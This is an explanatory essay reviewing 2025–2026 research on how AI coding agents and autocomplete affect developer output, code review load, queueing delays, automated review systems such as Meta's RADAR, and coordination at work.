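The release figures cover far fewer people than the commit figures. The method divides by each person's earlier average, so it has to exclude anyone who had no releases in the eleven weeks before adoption, including people who shipped a first project thanks to an agent. That leaves about 14,000 of the 121,000 agent adoptions. The remaining developers are probably busier than average, and busy developers gain less. Among the most active quarter of supervised-agent users, commits rose 62% rather than 109%. If the people who release software resemble that group, the fair comparison is between gains of roughly 60% in commits and 20% in releases, so the gain is still much smaller for releases.

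The steady decline in gains from lines of code to releases also depends on who is in the sample. One check split developers into tenths by their earlier output on each measure. The top tenth changed 3% fewer lines, made 12% more commits and had 1% fewer releases. Most of the gain in lines came from people who had been writing little code, with an estimated increase of over 13,000% for the bottom tenth.

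### Fitting the model to autocomplete

Demirer and colleagues used only the autocomplete estimates to find θ (the weight of upstream output) and σ (the elasticity of substitution) in their pass-through formula, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. Agents also help at later layers, so the estimates for agents mix gains carried over from earlier layers with gains made directly at later ones.

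The researchers took the 228% rise in lines as the initial gain and applied the formula five times, once for each later layer, with the same θ and σ each time. The pair of values that came closest to reproducing the five measured gains was θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25. The overall steepness of the decline mostly determines θ, while σ depends on whether the loss is concentrated at the start or spread evenly.

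Putting each tool's measured gain in lines into the formula with those values gives these predictions, with the measured gain after the slash:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% / 51% | 58% / 187% | 58% / 52% |
| Commits | 30% / 36% | 32% / 109% | 32% / 34% |
| Pull requests | 19% / 11% | 20% / 65% | 20% / 72% |
| Projects | 13% / 14% | 13% / 26% | 13% / 14% |
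| Releases | 9% / 10% | 9% / 20% | 9% / none |

The formula predicts less than a third of the measured gain in files, commits and pull requests for supervised agents. The researchers expected a shortfall, because these agents edit several files at once and help people prepare commits and pull requests. For autonomous agents, the predictions are close to the measured gains except for pull requests, which the agents create directly. That agreement is weak evidence for the model, because lines of code rose so much with every tool that the formula is near its ceiling. It predicts almost the same gains whether lines rise by 228% or 741%.

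The loss is largest at the first layer because the imbalance between code and human effort is greatest there. Autocomplete raised lines of code by about 1.7 doublings, and the model predicts increases of 0.6 of a doubling for files, 0.4 for commits and 0.25 for pull requests. Measured in doublings, the first layer passes on 37% of the gain, the second 61% and the third 67%. By the later layers, the extra output is modest compared with the effort available to handle it, so each layer passes on a larger share, approaching the 75% set by θ. If σ were 1, every layer would pass on exactly 75%.

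The estimate of σ therefore depends heavily on the figure for lines of code, the least trustworthy row of the table. If the fit starts from files instead, a σ of 1 with θ at 0.65 matches the four remaining autocomplete gains about as well as a σ of 0.25 with θ at 0.75. With a σ of 1, there is no ceiling on the gain from unlimited code. The decline in the later rows holds under either value, but those rows alone are not enough to show that code and human effort are strong complements.

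The results for Docker raise a related doubt. Given Docker's 183% gain in lines of code, the same formula predicts gains of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later layers, and the measured gains were 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%. Any tool that leads people to write more code may run into the same human limits, or lines of code may simply rise more than releases whenever someone has a busy spell. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylized and the parameters suggestive, which seems right.

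### New apps and their users

The growth in overall GitHub activity is consistent with the individual estimates. By early 2026, more than 5% of all commits to public projects carried Claude Code's signature. Merged pull requests and new projects both rose above their earlier trends from about the start of 2025, with a larger rise in pull requests.

To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues collected data on Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (which distributes browser extensions) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. They measured use by the ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months.

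| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 | Total early use of new apps | Share with a tiny audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | flat | 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | flat | small rise (under 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as before | 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |
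| SourceForge | no clear change | no clear change | not measured | not measured |

Google Play's recovery follows a long decline from more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020. The store removes many more apps than the other stores do, which makes its numbers noisy. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to make a difference.

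The researchers offer two explanations for why use stayed flat but cannot distinguish between them. The extra apps may be poor. AI makes it easy to publish something, but developers still have to test it, polish it and find out what people want. Or the apps may be good enough but hard to find, because users have limited attention and search rankings don't expand when more apps arrive. Agents had been widely available for barely a year when the data ended, so a slow response from users is plausible. Following the 2025 apps for longer would help, since apps that are slow to spread should gain users later. But if good apps stay hard to find among the new arrivals, a longer follow-up would not settle the question.

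Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the new apps did not match people's needs better, since a growing share failed to reach even a small audience. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of apps that reach an audience can rise even as their share falls. For example, if new App Store apps rose from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may therefore have found a niche app that suited them better, even though total ratings didn't rise. Ratings and downloads are also crude measures of how much a free app is worth to someone. Counting new apps also leaves out improvements to existing ones, where much professional development work goes.

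### How far the estimates hold up

AI tools tend to write longer code than people do, so the 741% rise in lines need not mean much more working software. Demirer and colleagues respond that verbose code cannot inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases. They add that gains also shrink from layer to layer for autocomplete users, who accept or reject each suggestion. The main result holds without counting lines of code, since supervised agents lead to 109% more commits but only 20% more releases. However, verbose code could still distort the estimate of σ.

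Developers might also split the same work into more commits when committing becomes easier. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) notes that developers make more and smaller commits when they know someone is counting. Demirer and colleagues argue that smaller commits would make the gains at higher layers look too large, which would work against their finding that gains shrink. That is true of the step from lines to commits, but inflated commits would exaggerate the loss between commits and releases. They also respond, more convincingly, that the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption. A small comparison in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) is consistent with this. The median of 41 commits by the agent OpenHands added 52 lines, against 28 lines for 58 human commits in the same projects. Nobody has made an equivalent check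 on releases, which could have become larger without becoming more frequent.

People choose whether to adopt a tool, and matching on past commits cannot remove every difference between adopters and non-adopters. The best evidence that the tools matter comes from timing. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits stabilized during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5 in late November. Early autocomplete users, whose underlying model did not change in the period studied, had no such rise. The autocomplete estimate of 36% is also reasonably close to the 26% from randomized field experiments, but no comparable experiments support the estimate for agents.

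The study covers only public projects. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers found that their method identified 24.2% of people who used the Copilot autonomous agent. The rest used it only in private projects. Public projects accounted for 72.9% of the identified users' agent use, which the researchers take as a sign that their picture of these developers' work is representative. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about roughly a quarter of the agent's users, but little evidence about the rest.

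Without a measure of quality, the results could overstate or understate the gain. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of agents in software projects, warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%. If releases got worse in the same way, a 30% rise in their number would overstate the gain. But *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, and that human bug fixes followed AI commits less often than chance would predict. Both findings could be right, because a revert reflects a fault someone has already noticed, while code that is hard to follow may cause trouble only later. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that links AI use to faster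 but less stable delivery. Because the survey is observational, it cannot show that AI caused the instability.

The estimates have not changed since May. Eastwood repeated them in September, and *Beyond Code Generation* takes them as given and calls the pattern a "throughput paradox". The closest work to a replication is by Chen and Stratton, who also cover the company software that the GitHub study leaves out. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, between 2021 and early 2026. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because a firm's figures include employees who hardly use the tools.

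Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues that teams resolved in Jira, a widely used project tracker, where a resolved issue normally means that the code is in use. They also counted completed features and projects. Neither measure rose significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain in output above 12%. Issues might have grown larger, which would hide a real increase, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change.

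In the firms, however, most of the gain in lines of code carried through to pull requests and the loss came between pull requests and finished work, whereas on GitHub most of the gain disappeared before the pull request. The GitHub pattern may be due in large part to developers who wrote little code before adopting AI and a great deal afterward. For a company, the more useful finding is that its developers can submit about a fifth more pull requests without finishing noticeably more work. Chen and Stratton attribute this shortfall to code review.

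## Code review when code arrives faster

A reviewer opens a pull request, works out what the author was trying to do, and reads the changed lines and enough of the surrounding code to judge whether the change fits. With the spreadsheet export, she might notice that the code drops transactions that have no date, or that another team already maintains a function that does half the job. A tool that finds bugs does only part of this work, because review also spreads knowledge of the code and makes the whole team responsible for it (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

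Few people can review changes to a given piece of code well, because a reviewer needs to know the code already. These people are often the most experienced developers on the team, and they have to fit everyone's pull requests around writing their own features. If an agent lets one developer submit three times as many changes, her colleagues have three times as much of her work to read. A change that takes half an hour to review may also wait two days for a reviewer to be free.

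Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Developers at Microsoft reported about two hours in 2024, but the researchers invited only people who had recently commented on code, so the gap doesn't show that reviewing time has grown that much. However, 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier.

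### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses told its developers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use, and it had many new projects. The paper treats the company's gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

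Everyone received the target on the same day, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from anything else that changed that month. But developers started using the AI tools at different times, which usage logs recorded. The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Adopters' output was flat before they started, which supports the assumption, but some may have changed how they worked in other ways at the same time.

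Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Very little changed when the company issued the order. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew with use until it was about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, among both AI users and non-users. Better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI may have caused it. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

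The lower figure is uncertain because most of it comes from the link between accumulated use and output, and productive developers accumulate use faster. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. By 2026 the company also had few non-users left to compare with.

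The records contain no sign that people inflated the number of pull requests to meet the public target, for instance by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of pull requests for new features grew faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856 a month.

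These checks show that developers submitted more code, and more substantial code. He and colleagues had no records of finished features, so they couldn't tell whether customers received more. Chen and Stratton had such records for their 718 firms and found no significant rise in finished features.

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) found a similar gain in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of Copilot use with the same person's weeks of no use. At equal time spent in the code editor and the web browser, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of use, 39% more in moderate weeks and 21% more in light weeks.

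An engineer might use more AI in weeks when everything is going well. To test this, Heilman and colleagues replaced Copilot for code with Copilot in Word, Excel and other office programs, and the relationship with pull requests almost vanished. An engineer's use also did little to predict teammates' pull requests, as it would if a team deadline were driving both. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in the kind of work. An engineer may write few prompts and open few pull requests in a week spent tracing an obscure fault, but many of both in a week spent on well-defined features, and the hours in the editor could be identical. But holding hours fixed also leaves out any time the tool saved, which would make the estimate too low.

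Engineers also gave more reviews in their heavy weeks, so they weren't finding time to write code by neglecting their colleagues' work. But review counts don't measure how carefully people read the code, and that care changed a great deal at the company with the doubling target.

### Who read the extra code

Total pull requests at that company grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

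The percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The next table uses these totals to convert the percentages to approximate counts.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

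The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. Almost all the additional pull requests were therefore either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, but they are unlikely to have read twice as much code with the same care.

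Pull requests that people still reviewed and commented on took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank in 2026 only because more changes bypassed this kind of review. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from obviously worse code.

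The short-term evidence mostly suggests that thinner review did not let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The gain under the doubling target also did not come from padding the count with trivial changes.

The same records also partly support the pessimists. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the researchers can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even as their share of pull requests fell, and users are affected by the number of faults as well as the rate. Reverts also happen only when someone notices a problem soon after the change, whereas code that nobody on the team understands may cause no trouble until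 someone has to alter it a year later. In an interview, Newman and colleagues heard about an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way people usually view their mail, which the team realised only after merging it.

### When a lower average means a longer wait

Rework, such as repairing that mail fault, takes time from the people who review new code. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to work out how rework can lengthen waits even when AI reduces the average work per task.

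Take one experienced developer who handles requests as they arrive, at random times. She can do each task by hand, or check a draft that AI produces at almost no cost in human time. If λ (lambda) is the number of tasks arriving per hour and T is the number of hours of her time a task takes, including any rework, then the average wait before she starts on a task is

average wait = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))

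Here E[T] is the average of T and E[T²] is the average of its square. The term λ × E[T] is the share of her time that is taken up, and the bracket in the denominator is the share that is free. If her free time halves, the wait doubles. The formula squares T because long tasks delay others in two ways. A five-hour task is five times as likely as a one-hour task to be in progress when the next one arrives, and on average it has five times as long left to run, so it counts 25 times as much.

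Suppose tasks done by hand average one hour, with a squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean) of 0.5. The mean squared task time, E[T²], is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With AI, each draft needs 0.4 hours of review, and 10% come back for five hours of rework. The average is 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9 hours, 10% less than by hand. But nine tasks in ten take 0.4 hours and the tenth takes 5.4, so E[T²] is 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 29.16 = 3.06, about twice the figure for work done by hand.

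| Tasks per hour | Time taken up, by hand | Average wait, by hand | Time taken up, with AI | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.3 hours | 27% | 0.6 hours |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1.1 hours | 54% | 2.0 hours |
| 0.9 | 90% | 6.8 hours | 81% | 7.2 hours |
| 0.95 | 95% | 14.3 hours | 86% | 10.0 hours |
| 1.05 | over 100% | grows without limit | 95% | 29.2 hours |

When 0.6 tasks arrive an hour, the AI route cuts her average work per task by 10%, but tasks wait almost twice as long. It shortens the wait only when more than about 0.91 tasks arrive an hour. At 0.95 tasks an hour, the 10% saving nearly triples her free time, from 5% to 14.5%, which outweighs the occasional long repair. Bartolucci and Vivo call the gap between lower average work and a longer wait the "variance wedge".

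The wait grows more because individual repairs are large than because of their total. If half the drafts came back for one hour of repair each, the average time per task would still be 0.9 hours, but at 0.6 tasks an hour the wait would be only 0.7 hours, shorter than by hand. A team that finds faults while they are small can therefore shorten its queue without reducing total rework.

The example so far has kept the number of tasks the same. Faster drafting may well bring in more of them, an effect Bartolucci and Vivo leave for later work. If our developer's tasks doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 an hour, as the load per reviewer did at the company with the doubling target, she would face 1.08 hours of work every hour and never catch up. Cutting her review time to 0.2 hours per draft would reduce the work to 0.84 hours if the share of drafts that come back stayed at 10%. But if the lighter review let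 that share rise to 13%, the queue would again grow without limit.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that a sensible reviewer will review more lightly under pressure anyway. In their model she checks a draft only if the probability that it contains an error is above

θ / (κ × K)

where θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of her time, including the delay to everyone waiting, κ (kappa) measures how fast review reduces the risk, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. With κ at 2 and K at 10, she checks drafts with more than a 5% chance of error when θ is 1. If a longer queue raises θ to 4, she lets everything below 20% through. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted fit this rule, although people might also approve without comment because they are tired or trust the AI reviewer.

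The example uses invented figures, and Bartolucci and Vivo test their theory only on simulated tasks. The result also depends on how she organises her day, because the formula treats review and repair as one continuous stretch of work. If repairs instead came back later as separate tasks, at random times, the wait at 0.6 tasks an hour would be roughly 1.7 hours, still longer than when the work is done by hand. If she could also put a repair aside whenever a new draft arrived, new drafts would wait only about four minutes on average, but repairs would take longer to finish. Real teams do some of this, so the model is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting the length of an actual queue. Repairs are one of those quantities, so a company that wants to know whether AI helps has to record them, including those that other teams make.

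### Whether AI reviewers relieve the load

When code arrives faster than people can read it, the obvious answer is to have AI read it too. GitHub introduced an AI reviewer for Copilot in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, and a person still decides whether to merge them. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied its effect on public Python projects by comparing 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not. Maintainers are the people who look after a project and approve changes to it.

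Maintainers with the AI reviewer handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts are programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a component to its latest version, and only a few are coding agents.

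Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer makes review more efficient but adds to the burden by attracting more submissions. But maintainers may turn on an AI reviewer just as they expect a busy spell, which could also explain the rise in the first month. The evidence on speed is mixed. With AI review, the merge rate at any given moment was about 4% higher for pull requests from people and about 21% lower for those from automated accounts. The comparison group was all pull requests without AI review, most of them from people, so the lower rate for automated accounts may partly reflect how long maintainers leave automated submissions waiting.

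In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI in their own reviewing. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The tools may still help, since interviewees described turning to AI because they were already overwhelmed, which would produce the same pattern. Total review time can also rise even when each review is faster. If each review takes 30% less time but there are twice as many, a reviewer has 40% more to do.

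Checking the AI reviewer also takes time. More than half of respondents (54%) said its comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried as often that their own review was inadequate after relying on it. Other surveys also suggest that developers spend some of the time they save writing code on checking it. Frequent AI users among the 415 practitioners surveyed for *The Fast and Spurious* (2026) reported faster tasks and more output, but also a heavier review burden and continuing effort to verify AI output. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents called low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers a problem, though only 25.9% called it a major one.

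The clearest example of reducing the review load is at Meta, where software approves some changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year and lines per human-written change about doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta's system, RADAR, first sorts changes by who or what wrote them and excludes sensitive code. A statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause a serious failure, and a language model reviews the code. The language model can approve a change only with high confidence, and only if every part falls into a permitted category, such as removing unused code or adding tests. The change must then pass further automated checks before it is merged.

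The limits depend on where a change comes from. For changes written by people, only the 5% with the lowest estimated risk qualify by default. For changes from approved AI routines with a clean record over the past 60 days, the half with the lowest estimated risk qualify. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Its median review time was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which can't be right as written, because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%.

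Changes that went through RADAR were reverted a third as often as others and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Because the system selects changes that look safe, these ratios are weak evidence of whether it reviews as well as a person would on the same change, but they do suggest that it sorts changes effectively. Automation also created some of the review work that RADAR removes, since many of the changes come from Meta's own AI maintenance tools and people might never have made them by hand.

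RADAR saves reviewers time because they no longer have to decide on a defined class of changes, whereas with a tool that only adds comments they still have to decide on every one. The company in the study by He and colleagues also kept up partly by approving some pull requests automatically. On GitHub, by contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human-written ones. But for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had set the agent to work. Whether human oversight looks stronger or weaker than for human-written code depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

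Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes other than AI review had helped most. In their top two, 27% included expecting code authors to review their own work before submitting it, and 26% included giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Nobody has measured how much either one helps. Both require authors to use some of the time they saved for checking and explaining, so they would reduce the task speedup of writing code in order to shorten the review queue.

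## Waiting for other people

Features also wait for people other than reviewers. Before anyone writes the spreadsheet export, a product manager has to decide whether it is worth building and what it should contain. The legal department may have to approve letting customers' financial data leave the app. The team that looks after the transaction database may need to add a missing field, and the request goes to the bottom of its list of work. If two people disagree about how to handle foreign currencies, the decision has to wait until everyone is free to meet. An AI tool can draft the specification and the request to the legal department in minutes, but people still have to respond to them.

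### Hands-on time and elapsed time

Suppose an export feature takes 20 working days from request to release. The developer works on it for five of those days, two on coding and three on design, testing and answering questions. For the other 15 days, it waits for other people. A tool that makes coding four times faster cuts the two days of coding to half a day. This reduces the developer's working time by 30%, from 5 days to 3.5, but the total time by only 7.5%, from 20 days to 18.5.

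Even the 7.5% disappears if she codes while she is waiting for something else. Say the legal department needs four days to read the design, and she writes the code in the meantime. The code takes her two days by hand or half a day with the tool. Either way, she gets the approval on the fourth day and the release date doesn't move.

| | Hands-on days | Elapsed days |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5 | 20 |
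| Coding 4 times faster, nothing else under way | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| Coding 4 times faster, during a wait | 3.5 | 20 |
| No tool, waits a tenth shorter | 5 | 18.5 |

Trimming a tenth off the waits brings the release forward as much as the fourfold coding speedup does at best.

Job productivity counts hours worked, though, and the developer works on other features during the 15 days of waiting. At five hands-on days each, she can finish four features in 20 days if she keeps four in progress at once. At 3.5 days each, she could finish 43% more, but she would need about 5.3 in progress, because work in progress equals the rate of finishing multiplied by the elapsed time of each piece (Little's law). She would then have more half-finished work to keep track of, and the product manager, the legal department and the database team would each get 43% more requests from her. If any of them was already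 working at full capacity, the requests would pile up and she would finish no more features than before.

Sometimes a developer has nothing useful to do while she waits. If the next feature depends on how customers react to this one, she can't start it until they have used this one, so even a large saving in hands-on time does little to speed up the product.

### Email and meetings

The best experimental evidence on which parts of a working week one person can change alone comes from a randomized trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. The firms kept to the random assignment for six months. Microsoft's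 usage records showed how people spent their time, but not what they wrote.

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers who were offered the tool spent 1.3 hours less, but only some of them used it much. Among those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated drop was 3.6 hours, or 31%. That estimate assumes that less regular users saved no time, so it is probably somewhat too high. Part of the drop may also come from batching, because regular users did their email in fewer sessions and the measure counts gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as email time. Regular users answered about as many conversations as before and gained roughly four hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour.

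Meeting time didn't fall, even though people with Copilot used it most in meetings, mainly to get summaries and lists of things to follow up. Time in meetings averaged 5.2 hours a week, and people with Copilot spent about five minutes more, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

Dillon and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a change needs other people's agreement. A worker can change how she reads and answers her inbox without asking anyone. To shorten a weekly meeting, she has to persuade everyone who attends, and if she skips it and reads the summary, the others still meet and decide without her. The researchers also considered whether AI had made meetings more useful, leading people to spend the time they saved on more discussion. That should have changed the kinds of meetings people attended, but the researchers found little sign of it. The only habit that changed was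 joining late or leaving early, which a person can do alone, and it rose by just half a percentage point from 31% of meetings.

Shared documents don't fit this explanation as well. When regular users led a document that colleagues also edited, they finished it about three days sooner, where the average was twelve days, though the saving could plausibly be anything from under one day to more than five. Documents they wrote alone took as long as before. The researchers suggest that AI helped people keep up with colleagues' edits. If so, AI can shorten a wait when the only cause is that someone hasn't caught up yet.

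For a regular user, 3.6 hours is 9% of a 40-hour week, so the job speedup would be at most about 1.10. The trial didn't measure output. It also couldn't show what happens when a whole team changes how it works, because firms could buy only 300 licences each and the median participant had one close coworker with access. Workers with more licensed coworkers didn't change their meetings more than others did, but even in that group only 37% of close coworkers had the tool on average.

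Developers with newer tools describe much the same pattern. In the survey for *The Fast and Spurious*, about nine in ten reported no change in how many meetings they attended or how long they spent in them, and frequent AI users differed little from the rest. The researchers attribute this to the tools supporting individual tasks, whereas collaboration depends on people reaching a shared understanding.

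### Coordination in software teams

AI can also increase the coordination that software projects need. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied 7,637 public GitHub projects in 2021 and 2022, when Copilot was only an autocomplete tool. GitHub gave them the share of each project's developers who used Copilot each month. They predicted what each Copilot project would have done without the tool from projects whose developers worked in code editors that Copilot didn't support.

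Merged pull requests rose 5.9%, and the average time from submitting one to merging it rose 8%. By Little's law, a project with both changes would have about 14% more of these pull requests open at any moment. Comments per merged pull request rose 6.5%, mostly because each participant wrote more of them. The experienced developers who approve changes completed more reviews than before, so writing their own code doesn't appear to have kept them from reviewing. The time from first review to merging also rose, so waiting for a first review doesn't explain the whole delay.

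The extra time fell mainly on people outside a project's core team. Core developers know the code and its history and can merge changes themselves, but occasional contributors need a core developer's approval. Song and colleagues found that after Copilot arrived, occasional contributors' pull requests took longer to merge relative to the project's average and drew more comments asking them to explain the context. Copilot had made it easier to write a change without knowing the project, and the people who did know it had to supply the missing understanding afterwards.

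The net effect was still positive. The number of pull requests merged within a day rose 3.5%, and the number merged within ten days rose 5.1%, while bugs reported per merged change stayed about the same. Coordination took away part of a small gain. These were volunteers using an early tool, so the percentages are weak evidence about a company that uses agents. The coordination effect may well be stronger there, because agents make it even easier to change unfamiliar code.

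Developers at companies attribute much of the delay to things outside their own work. One told Engineering Enablement that much of the slowdown came from "other teams, services or processes". Another listed alignment, planning and scoping among the real bottlenecks, and a third mentioned change management and regulation. Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* surveyed 3,500 developers and managers with help from Wakefield Research. Half of the developers said they lost ten or more hours a week, which Atlassian attributes largely to organizational inefficiencies. According to the news site Techzine, the biggest losses came from looking for information, adapting to new technology and switching between tools, and working with other teams had become a bigger bottleneck than before. Atlassian has an interest in this diagnosis because it makes Jira and other software for coordinating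 teams, and the losses are the respondents' own estimates.

Companies partly choose how long their engineers wait for decisions about what to build. According to the newsletter Engineering Leadership, a manager at Anthropic thinks product managers matter more now because engineers can build so quickly that the hard part is choosing the right thing to build. The same article reports that OpenAI has about 30 engineers for each product manager and that some smaller companies have no product managers. Engineers who decide for themselves don't have to wait for a product manager, but their company may build more things that nobody wanted.

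### Doing the other person's part

Many hand-offs exist because no one person knows enough to do the whole job. A developer who can't design a screen or doesn't know how the data is stored has to wait for a designer or a database specialist. If an AI tool supplies enough of that knowledge, the developer can do the work herself without waiting.

In the 20-day example, suppose three of the waiting days were for a designer. With AI, the developer designs the export screen herself in half a day. Her hands-on time rises from 3.5 days to 4, while elapsed time falls from 18.5 days to 16. A study that timed only her tasks would record this as a loss.

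Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, and several described changes in how they worked with colleagues. One said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now be done in a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues there to comment. Another said they depended on their team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% "crucial". About half reported no change in how they worked with their teams. The interviewees work for the company that makes the AI tool they use, and they were describing their own work from memory.

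*The Cybernetic Teammate* offers firmer evidence that AI can stand in for a colleague's knowledge. In this field experiment, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher and individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher. Without AI, research and development staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely vanished.

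In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, one person with AI did at least as well as two without it, and didn't have to find a time to meet. Each participant or pair generated five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for those with AI, whose final proposals were still better because all their ideas were better. The experiment stopped at a proposal, so it provides no evidence on how long a company waits for people to approve budgets, test safety and book factory time before the proposal becomes a product.

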